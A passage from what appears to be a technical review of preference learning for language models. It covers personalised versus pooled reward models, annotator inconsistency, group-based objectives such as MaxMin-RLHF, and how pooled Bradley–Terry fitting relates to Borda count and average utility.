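Fine-tuning clearly helped, but three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled labels. The personal codes added a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100. Their advantage in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first at the end.

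Even this small advantage may not come entirely from personal differences. The two fine-tuned models had different training objectives, and participants did not try a version with somebody else's code. But the labels were two years old, so any personal benefit must have come from preferences that lasted that long.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that even in a sample this diverse, people share enough preferences for most of them to benefit from pooled training. They also point out that a pooled model can personalise indirectly. People who ask about different things may want different kinds of answers, and the model can learn this from the prompts without knowing who wrote them. If returning participants raised the same topics as before, the pooled model may already have been partly adapted to them, so personal codes could add little even if people's preferences differ.

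When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. But people can hold a stable general view, such as that an AI model should be honest, without consistently preferring one of two honest answers. Participants may also have agreed out of politeness or because the description was vague.

The study also casts doubt on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same four conversations. It identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o held its own conversations in each participant's place, those conversations were much more alike than the real ones. This is another reason to doubt Shenfeld and colleagues' estimate of six shared rewards for PRISM, which relied mostly on simulated participants.

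### People who contradict themselves

Personal weights can help predict only choices that people would make again, and annotators often contradict themselves. In 31% of trials in the follow-up study, participants ranked one model first but gave their highest rating to a different one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM's original ratings. They found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical items, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant rated a standard chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

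The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 contradictions reflected non-attitudes and 14 reflected constructed preferences. These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. They also thought it implausible that anyone could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every contradiction about generic content as a non-attitude.

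They found more inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

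Inconsistency of this kind could also create the appearance of groups. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. An analyst who clustered these annotators by their ratings might report a strict type and a permissive type, even though some of the permissive annotators were just inconsistent. Demographics, ideology and personality explained little of the inconsistency, so the analyst couldn't easily remove such annotators in advance.

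Inconsistency also limits how accurate a personal model can be. In the memory study described earlier, annotators took the same side in 68% of repeated comparisons. If that rate is typical, even a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 80% of their choices, since someone who picks A 80% of the time repeats a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67% on Community Alignment, so inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain why the personal weights were useless. Some of the remaining gap could come from lasting differences between people, and some from qualities that everyone likes but the model can't detect.

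### Why personal weights did not help

The simplest explanation is that annotators differ little in lasting ways, at least about everyday prompts. The small benefit of personal codes for returning PRISM users is consistent with this, as is the weak effect of length in Community Alignment, where annotators preferred the response with more words in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. Equal numbers of people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones would produce a similar figure, but personal weights should then have improved predictions, provided the embeddings represented length clearly.

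Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and found that the weights from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own weights did. This doesn't show that annotators share preferences. Two large random samples from a sharply divided population would each contain the same mixture of groups, so they would also resemble each other.

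A second possibility is that each person gave too few labels. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose personal tastes are half as strong as shared ones and spread evenly over eight directions that the model already has.

| Training pairs per person | Share of personal variation that partial pooling recovers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9% | 0.2 points |
| 135 | 46% | 1 point |
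| Unlimited | 100% | 2 points |

The typical Community Alignment annotator had about 135 pairs for training, after the researchers set aside 40% of the data. A gain of one percentage point would be about five times the variation between training runs, so the researchers would probably have noticed it. With 15 pairs per person, as in the test with planted groups, the gain would be hard to distinguish from zero. These figures are optimistic because the model also has to learn the directions, and because three pairs from one choice contain less information than three separate choices. A shortage of labels is still a convincing explanation for PRISM, but a weaker one for Community Alignment.

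The responses may also have been too alike for differences to show. This is likely for PRISM, given its 50-word limit, and less likely for Community Alignment, whose creators asked for responses with diverse values. But a reward model can have similar embeddings for responses that a person would find different. Eldagla and colleagues measured the embedding directions for 11 concepts and found that those for "safety" and "values" were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. These embeddings would make it hard to model someone who cares about one and not the other. The overlap may arise because developers train reward models to give a single score for quality, which favors representing what people agree on.

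The most likely explanation for the Community Alignment result is that most annotators' lasting differences are small compared with the preferences they share, or that they lie in features this reward model barely represents. The result is evidence against large groups with strongly opposed preferences about features the model does represent, but it is much weaker evidence about small minorities. If personal weights improved predictions by five percentage points for 2% of annotators and did nothing for the rest, average accuracy would rise by only 0.1 points, too little for this test to detect.

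## What each structure implies for reward models conditioned on groups

If annotators' lasting differences are as small as the Community Alignment test suggests, training a separate reward model for each group will help little on everyday prompts. On subjects where people differ more, such as religion, the gain depends on whether the groups are real, how large they are and how the developer uses their rewards.

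### How developers build group models

A developer first needs a way to group annotators. Demographic data such as country or gender are easy to collect, but the value-profile study found that groups based on people's answers predict ratings better. The developer could instead look for groups in the labels, but Kim and colleagues warn that describing each user separately and then clustering the descriptions is unreliable when users have given few labels.

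The next step is to fit a reward for each group. *PAFO* (2026) describes a shortcut for minorities, which is to train one reward model on everyone's labels and then continue training it on the minority's labels. The first model takes each user's history as input, but it still tends to learn the majority's preferences because the majority supplies most of the data.

The developer can then assign each new user to a group and use that group's model. This takes only a few answers if the groups' preferences differ widely. In the baptism example, typical members of the smaller group pick the religious answer 95% of the time, compared with 12% for the larger group, so a new user who picks it twice has about a 96% chance of being in the smaller group. The developer can instead combine the groups' rewards to train a single language model for everyone.

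### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an influential way to combine rewards. They find the groups by expectation-maximisation, then train the language model π to achieve

max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is group u's reward and the average is over prompts x and the model's responses y. The last term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise it.

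The objective compares rewards between groups, but labels don't fix a reward's absolute level. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards could change which group counts as worst off, so a developer has to choose a common scale and a common zero point, such as each group's average reward for the original model's answers.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward must misrepresent groups that differ. If φ* is the list of parameters that best fits everyone's labels and φ_u is the list that best fits group u's, then

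‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D).

Here η_u is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much more distinctive its choices are than those of any other group, and D is a limit on the size of the features. The bound arises because a pooled model fits the average choice rate. Suppose 10% of annotators choose the shorter answer 90% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 36% no matter how many labels are collected, which is 54 percentage points below the minority's rate but only 6 above the majority's.

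In an experiment with annotators simulated by GPT-4, a pooled reward model's accuracy for one of two groups fell from 70.4% when the groups were equal in size to 42.0% when the other group was ten times as large. In the second case, the model favoured the response that the minority had rejected more often than the one it preferred.

The evidence for the MaxMin remedy is weaker. Judged by GPT-4, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's in 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons for the same two groups. A model trained with one reward, pooled from both groups in equal numbers, won 56.0% and 52.0% against the original model. The test used only 50 prompts, and the researchers gave the algorithm the number of groups.

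Raising the lowest reward is not always the best way to help the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) tested this approach on survey questions, with countries as groups. The approach made the results fairly equal across countries, but the worst-off country did better under a method that adjusted each group's influence during training.

None of this shows that annotators form discrete groups. If annotators' preferences follow a bell curve and an analyst splits it in half, the two halves still choose differently on average, so a pooled reward misrepresents both halves too.

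### Sharing structure between groups

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward to that group's labels alone, so it struggles with small groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of its experiments and found that a minority needed to make up about 20% of annotators to get anywhere near parity with the majority. They instead write each group's list of feature weights as

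θ_u = B w_u,

where each of the K columns of B represents a trait and w_u is the group's mix of traits, with non-negative shares that sum to one. LoRe has the same structure, but with people in place of groups. Everyone's labels help to estimate B. If a response has 768 features and there are two traits, a new group adds one unknown number instead of 768.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error for every group then shrinks with the total number of labels, not just the group's own. This can't be right for very small groups, because only a group's own labels carry information about its mix. A group with one label could have almost any mix, however many labels other people gave.

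They tested the method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score for the finished model's responses.

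| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A MaxMin model trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics.

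Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate rewards did better when the minority was 15% or larger, perhaps because it then had enough labels of its own and the shared traits were a constraint. The MaxMin scores in mathematics also vary erratically, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The researchers gave both groups a trait in common and told the algorithm who belonged to which group. A developer couldn't count on either condition with real annotators.

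### If the groups are real

Suppose 95% of annotators have a weight of +1 on length and 5% have a weight of −3. When one answer is a unit longer than the other, a single model fitted to everyone predicts that people will choose the longer one 70% of the time. That is close to the majority's true rate of 73% but far from the minority's 5%. A separate model for each group would fix this. Fitting too few groups will repeat the mistake on a smaller scale by merging a small group into a larger one.

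Whether a small group should have its own model depends on how many labels it has and how many parameters they must determine. As a rough rule, a separate model with d weights has a squared error of about 4d/n after n labels, if the features are standardised and unrelated and most choices are fairly even. The pooled model's squared error for the group is (1 − η)²Δ², where η is the group's share and Δ is the typical difference between its rewards and everyone else's. The separate model is better once

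n > 4d / ((1 − η)²Δ²).

When a group makes up 10% of annotators and Δ is 1, a model with 4,096 features needs about 20,000 labels from that group. At 50 labels per person, that takes 400 group members and therefore a panel of 4,000 annotators. A model that uses six shared rewards needs only about 30 labels from the group. Halving Δ quadruples both label counts. This difference is why small groups benefit so much from shared structure, though penalising large weights would reduce the 20,000.

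### If preferences form a continuum

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* illustrates the case against pooling with a diagram in which users form clusters and the pooled model falls in the sparse region between them, where it suits nobody. If preferences instead follow a bell curve, the pooled model falls where users are most common.

Groups can still be useful when preferences vary continuously. Shashidhar and colleagues describe clustering as a trade-off between one reward model for everyone and an impractical number of personal ones. To see how good the trade-off is, suppose people differ along one dimension and a person's loss is the squared distance between their position and their model's. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) gives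 the positions that minimise the average loss for a given number of models. The table shows its results for a bell curve and two columns derived from them.

| Groups | Share of a single model's loss that remains | Outermost centre, in standard deviations from the mean | People in each outermost group | Outermost group's loss under a single model, compared with the average person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
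| 2 | 36% | 0.80 | 50% | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 12% | 1.51 | 16% | 2.5 times |
| 8 | 3% | 2.15 | 4% | 4.8 times |
| 16 | 1% | 2.73 | 0.8% | 7.6 times |

Even arbitrary groups therefore reduce the average loss, but two models serve about 31% of people worse than one would, because these people are closer to the overall mean than to either group's centre. People just either side of the mean get models 1.6 standard deviations apart, and a few noisy labels may put them in the wrong group. If the developer's estimates have a standard error of half a standard deviation, someone 0.2 standard deviations above the mean has a 34% chance of being put in the lower group.

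If people vary along six unrelated dimensions instead of one, cutting each in two takes 64 groups and still leaves 36% of the loss.

The last column of the table shows how much a guarantee for the worst-off group depends on the number of groups. With the same people and the same single model, an auditor will find no difference in loss if they divide the people into two groups, but will find two groups with nearly five times the average loss if they divide them into eight.

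When the distribution is lopsided, the number of groups can also change which model a developer trains. Suppose taste for detail follows an exponential distribution, in which most people care a little, a few care a great deal and the average is 1. The model with the lowest average loss is at 1. If the developer instead minimises the loss of the worst-off group, the model moves to 1.8 with two groups, 2.5 with four and 3.3 with eight. The model at 3.3 suits someone with a stronger taste for detail than 96% of people.

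*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in tests on film ratings. With 5 to 25 clusters, accuracy stayed at 75–76% and disparity between clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.11. With 50 clusters, disparity rose to 0.27, which the paper attributes to clusters running short of data. If preferences vary continuously, disparity would probably rise somewhat even with unlimited data, because smaller clusters can be more extreme.

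### Personal weights or a small set of rewards

Personal weights have no group boundaries, but they also have to be estimated from limited labels. In the earlier example about brevity, partial pooling put a weight of 0.2 on a person's own labels after 5 labels and 0.8 after 80. The table shows how much of a single model's loss remains at those two label counts if people's preferences follow a bell curve.

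| Method | 5 labels | 80 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 87% | 49% | 36% |
| Four groups | 82% | 29% | 12% |
| Eight groups | 81% | 23% | 3% |
| Personal weights with partial pooling | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Personal weights always do best, but after five labels they do only slightly better than four groups. A developer who knows little about each user can therefore choose between the two for other reasons, such as cost.

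If people with the same overall spread instead form two equal groups of identical members, assigning each person to the nearer group after 80 labels leaves 9% of a single model's loss, while partial pooling that assumes a bell curve leaves 20%. After 5 labels, however, assignment puts 31% of people in the wrong group and makes the loss 23% higher than a single model's. Weighting each group's reward by the probability that the person belongs to that group would avoid this.

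In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues fit a small set of reward functions to the spread of opinion without assigning any annotator to a group. Each function has a weight, and the set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the functions that score A above B have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, functions with 70% of the weight should score it higher.

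A modest number of reward functions can approximate the population's vote shares, however annotators' preferences are distributed. If we drew 25 annotators at random and used their true rewards, the share who preferred response A to response B would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the population's share. Those rewards are unknown, so Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the annotators' vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and so on. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models were often better calibrated than any single reward function that assigns all the votes in each comparison to one response, and the gains tapered off at around six models. This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% share for A by giving it a slightly higher reward than B. Halpern and colleagues would reply that a language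 model trained on that reward would still learn to favour A for everyone.

The functions in a calibrated set needn't correspond to types of people. Suppose half of the annotators want long, religious answers and half want short, secular ones. A set with one function for long, secular answers and another for short, religious ones would match the vote on pairs that differ only in length or only in religion. But a user choosing between the two functions would find that neither fits their preferences.

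Calibration also does little to protect small minorities. Leaving out a function that represents 5% of annotators changes the predicted share by at most 5 percentage points on any pair. Halpern and colleagues allow developers to remove functions that disagree sharply with the population, to keep out extreme views, but this could also remove harmless, unusual tastes.

User satisfaction also depends on how the developer uses the set of reward functions. If 70% of users prefer A, always showing A satisfies 70% of them. Choosing a function at random each time, with 70/30 odds, satisfies only 58% on average, but it gives the minority its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. Showing several answers, or letting users choose a model, could satisfy more people.

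### Reasons to use groups that are not natural

A developer may want groups for reasons unrelated to how preferences are distributed, such as accountability. A few group models are easier to inspect than millions of personal ones. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces harm to minorities back to the choice of training objective. It calls for audits before deployment, and these audits require groups to compare.

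A group model can help protect privacy because the developer needs to store only each user's group membership, not a detailed record of their tastes. But membership of a group learned from choices about prayer or abortion could reveal someone's religion. If a group is very small, the model may also memorise what particular members chose, as LoRe did with its training pairs.

The strongest argument for using demographic groups is that developers need them to check for discrimination. A developer who wants to know whether a model serves women as well as men has to compare results for women and men, even though gender explains very little of the variation in values. Groups that an algorithm finds in the labels can't replace demographic groups here, because they may cut across the groups that need protection.

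*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a guarantee for groups that the developer names in advance. The groups can overlap, so one person might be a woman, a parent and a remote worker. Six overlapping groups can produce up to 64 combinations, too many to train separately. The algorithm instead learns a mix of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted average of the mixes for their groups. With enough labels, no other fixed mix would beat the served responses by much in any group's own comparisons. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share, so adding groups requires few extra labels unless they are very small.

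Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training. They divided the best average rating that a single mix of coffees could give each group by the average rating the group actually got, so 1 matches the best single mix and higher is worse. For the worst-off of six groups, the figure was 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with a method that served everyone the same learned mix. Serving coffee at random did better than the shared mix for the worst-off group, at 1.12. The researchers had picked some of the groups because their tastes looked unusual in a separate sample, so the benefit might be smaller for other groups. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing an answer.

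The guarantee holds even when members of a group differ, but it is stronger when they are alike. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, the algorithm can come close to the best possible result for that group. If membership is unrelated to taste, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a single pooled mix.

A developer can therefore use personal weights to choose responses and then use named groups to check the results. The developer should publish the list of groups before running the check, because it would otherwise be easy to choose whatever number of groups makes the model look fair.

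## What each structure implies for pooling annotators' labels

Most developers who want one model for everyone fit a single reward model to all annotators' labels. If annotators differ only because they make errors, this is the best use of the data. If their tastes differ, the pooled model may not learn what they want on average. Whether it does depends less on whether annotators form groups than on whether their differences are symmetric, with as many people far above the average as far below it.

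### What a pooled model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of choices it wins, averaged over all the responses it could face. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score.

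Suppose 60% of annotators rank A above B above C, 40% rank B above C above A, and everyone always follows their ranking. A wins 60% of choices against each rival, so its Borda count (its average win rate) is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 70% and the pooled model ranks it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which can rank another response above one that beats every rival head to head. B is still a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

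Many researchers judge pooling by average utility instead, meaning the average reward that annotators give a response. Shirali and colleagues defend this standard in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Labels reveal only differences in reward, so each person's zero point is arbitrary. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those zero points. (Raising the lowest group's reward fails this test.)

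### Minorities with strong preferences

Borda count and average utility can disagree when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose 70% of annotators favour A by 1 unit of reward and 30% favour B by 4. B's average utility is 0.5 higher, because 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. But members of the larger group choose A 73% of the time and members of the smaller group 2%, so A wins about 52% of the pooled choices. The pooled model therefore gives A a reward about 0.07 higher than B's.

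Making the minority's preference stronger barely changes this result. If they favoured B by 40 units, annotators would still choose A 51% of the time, even though B's average utility would be 11.3 units higher than A's. A person can't choose B more than 100% of the time, so beyond some point a stronger preference no longer changes their labels.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same bias in terms of people's weights on features. If the feature differences between responses follow a bell curve, the pooled model learns an average of everyone's preferences, weighting each person in proportion to the variance of their choices. More decided annotators therefore have less influence. Someone who picks B 98% of the time has a variance of 0.02 on that pair, compared with 0.20 for someone who picks A 73% of the time.

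Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A model trained on everyone's labels learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

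Average utility is less clearly the right standard for preference labels. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency, but people can be consistent about things that hardly matter to them. An annotator who always picks the shorter answer may simply find length easy to judge. The model also assigns larger reward differences to careful annotators than to careless ones with the same tastes, so careful annotators count for more in the average. Borda count limits how much any one person can contribute, which is an advantage when the estimated strengths are doubtful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

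### Contested responses

Suppose instead that preferences vary symmetrically. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for any single pair, the majority then favours the response with the higher average utility. The pooled model gets the direction right, but it underestimates the size of the difference. If the reward difference follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the fitted difference is approximately

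m / √(1 + πs²/8).

With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3, the fitted difference is about 0.7, which is smaller than the fitted difference for a response that everyone prefers by exactly 1 unit.

A contested response can therefore rank too low. Suppose a user has lost a parent and there are three possible answers. Everyone prefers the warm answer to the plain one by 1 unit. Annotators prefer the religious answer to the plain one by 1.5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so about 31% prefer the plain one. The table shows each answer's Borda count with these three answers, and then after the developer adds a near-copy of the plain one.

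| Answer | Average utility | Borda count, three answers | Borda count with a second plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 1.5 | 61.2% | 63.0% |
| Warm | 1.0 | 58.7% | 63.5% |
| Plain | 0.0 | 30.1% | 36.7% |

With three answers, the pooled model ranks the religious one first. Adding another plain answer moves the warm one to first place, because the warm answer beats plain ones more often (73% of choices, against 67% for the religious answer). The religious answer still wins 56% of choices against the warm one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, in which every pairwise majority agrees with average utility but the pooled ranking does not.

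They also show that this can't happen if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Every response is then equally contested, so pooling doesn't penalize any response more than the others, and the pooled ranking matches average utility. This condition is plausible for careless errors but not for religious answers, which divide people more than plain answers do.

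Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study near-copies more generally. They prove that standard pooled fitting is not robust to them and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. Near-copies matter in practice because language models often produce several similar answers to a prompt.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer option within political groups, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. Changing these frequencies could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136 of them. They assumed that everyone with the same political leaning has the same rewards, so the results are only a rough guide to how often real datasets would have this problem.

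Either problem can arise with either structure. Preferences split between two equal groups are symmetric, so the majority choice matches the average preference on each pair. If half of annotators put the religious answer 4.5 units above the plain one and the other half put it 1.5 below, the average is again 1.5, and the religious answer wins 59% of choices. A skewed continuum, like unequal groups, can make the majority favour the answer with lower average utility. Suppose each person's preference for A over B is 4 units minus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 4.5. Average utility favours B by 0.5, but A wins 56% of choices.

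Shirali and colleagues also give an example with three groups of equal size. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The pooled model ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average utility. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but a developer who worried most about the least satisfied users might welcome it, because medium summaries give everyone a reward of 1, while long ones give two of the groups 0.

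### Why more labels don't help

Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't solve the problem. A wins 52% of choices in the 70/30 example, where average utility favours B, but it would win the same share if everyone favoured A by 0.07.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the average advantage can be impossible to recover even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited labels. Suppose A wins 60% of the pooled choices. If both annotators choose A 60% of the time, its average advantage is 0.4. If one chooses it 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, the average is 2.8. The average grows without limit as the first annotator's rate approaches 100%, so any method's estimate can be wrong by any amount. Two equally weighted annotators are always symmetric around their average, so the pooled choices still identify which response they prefer on average, but not how strongly.

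Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can reduce average utility. They set utilities between 0 and 1 and compare the best possible average with the average that a trained model achieves. Suppose each person makes one comparison, and a person with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite 99.3% of the time. Then for every training method, there is some population in which the model achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average.

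Ordinary RLHF can do much worse than this limit when developers restrict how far the language model moves from its starting point, as they usually do. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in pooled comparisons, stays close to the limit. These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose far less.

### The sign estimator

A developer can do better with anonymous labels by assuming that preferences are symmetric. If they are, the majority prefers the right response in each pair, and the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues relies on this. Ordinary fitting matches the share of people who chose each response, which puts contested responses at a disadvantage. The sign estimator instead finds the reward function that mispredicts the fewest labels. In the bereavement example, it ranks the religious answer first no matter how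 many plain copies the dataset contains. It can't help in the 70/30 example, where the majority prefers the wrong response.

With an estimator that counts mistakes, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for most standard estimators. The count changes in jumps as the reward model's parameters change, so training has to use a smooth approximation of it.

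The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, based on real Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one response to another. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's average ranking from about 12% of pairs to 8%. Preferences in this population weren't exactly symmetric, so the estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption.

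The sign estimator also beat latent class models with two, three and five groups, fitted by expectation-maximisation. The two-group model improved on a single pooled model, but the three- and five-group models did worse than the two-group model. Each simulated person had given only five labels, so this was a hard test for group models. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary pooling and several group models.

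### Several labels from each person

Records of who gave each label allow a developer to correct for the spread in preferences instead of assuming it is symmetric. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction. If m is the average reward difference and V its variance across people, then

share choosing A ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The paired labels provide an estimate of V. The approximation is good for moderate differences. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives 77%, close to the true 78%. With a standard deviation of 3, it gives 39% when the true share is 67%.

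The researchers also consider a much richer dataset, in which one member of every group labels each pair. A developer can then recover average utility exactly by training only on pairs where all the groups agree. Suppose one group favours A by 1 and another group of equal size favours B by 4. Both representatives choose A 1.3% of the time and both choose B 26.4% of the time. The log of the ratio of the first figure to the second is −3, the sum of the two groups' reward differences.

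This discards the other 72% of pairs, and the share discarded grows quickly with the number of groups. If ten groups were each evenly divided on a pair, their labels would all agree only once in 512 times. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any training objective of this kind that recovers average utility has to discard every disagreement. In a test with three simulated groups, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, and they did not account for the labels this discarded. They suggest that fitting a reward model to each group and averaging the results may be more practical.

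If preferences vary continuously, there is no list of groups to sample from, but a developer can ask each person about the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, analyse this approach without assuming any structure in how people differ. If someone chooses A in W of d comparisons, one of their methods estimates the reward difference as

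H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0,

and then averages the estimates across people. The table shows the expected average for the 70/30 example.

| Comparisons per person | Expected estimate of A's average advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 |
| 4 | +0.02 |
| 10 | −0.13 |
| 20 | −0.27 |
| Unlimited | −0.50 |

The estimate first has the correct sign at five comparisons. With ten, reaching two standard errors would take about 800 people.

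Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of comparisons each person must make grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. In another of their methods, most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. In one simulation, this method needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person. The main weakness is the assumption that an annotator's repeated choices are independent of each other, since annotators may remember their first answer.

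*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* offers a way to recover average preferences without repeated labels or annotators' names. The method relies on a psychological model in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Reading speed and distraction also affect response times, so the method may work better in a laboratory than in a commercial labelling project.

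### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods, using average utility as the standard.

| Method | Only errors differ | Tastes vary symmetrically | A minority has stronger tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on pooled labels | Works well | Can rank contested responses too low | Can favour the wrong response |
| Majority vote on each pair | Works, but wastes information | Works with many annotators per pair | Follows the majority |
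| Dawid–Skene | Works best if reliability varies | Mistakes unusual taste for poor work | Can count minority votes backwards |
| Partial pooling | Adds little | Works well | Understates the minority's preferences when labels are few |
| Separate fits | Noisy | Works with many labels each | Works with many labels each |

Majority vote works better than often assumed when tastes vary symmetrically. With enough annotators per pair, the religious answer wins against both of the others, so near-copies of the plain answer no longer affect the result. But with three annotators, a response favoured in 56% of choices loses the vote 41% of the time. When a minority differs sharply from everyone else, majority vote discards the minority's labels entirely. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of individual annotators recovered minority views that voting had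 removed.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure what is lost by keeping only a winning response. For each of 107 prompts about local questions, three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, which Chua and colleagues interpret as a sign of several valid cultural perspectives. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The study shows that losing responses are often acceptable, but the 79% figure is not evidence that different groups favour different responses.

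The Dawid–Skene model (1979) assumes that each item has one correct label and that annotators differ in how often they report it. It estimates both by expectation-maximisation. Its hidden classes are groups of items, not annotators. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds of A being correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The model therefore selects A despite the majority vote for B, which is sensible if the question has a correct answer.

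On questions of taste, the model treats people who disagree with the majority as inaccurate. If an annotator agrees with the estimated correct label only 10% of the time, the model counts their vote for B as 9-to-1 evidence for A. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make a similar assumption for reward models, in which people share one reward function but follow it more or less reliably. They interpret negative reliability as non-expert or adversarial behaviour, so their model could classify a minority with opposite tastes as adversarial.

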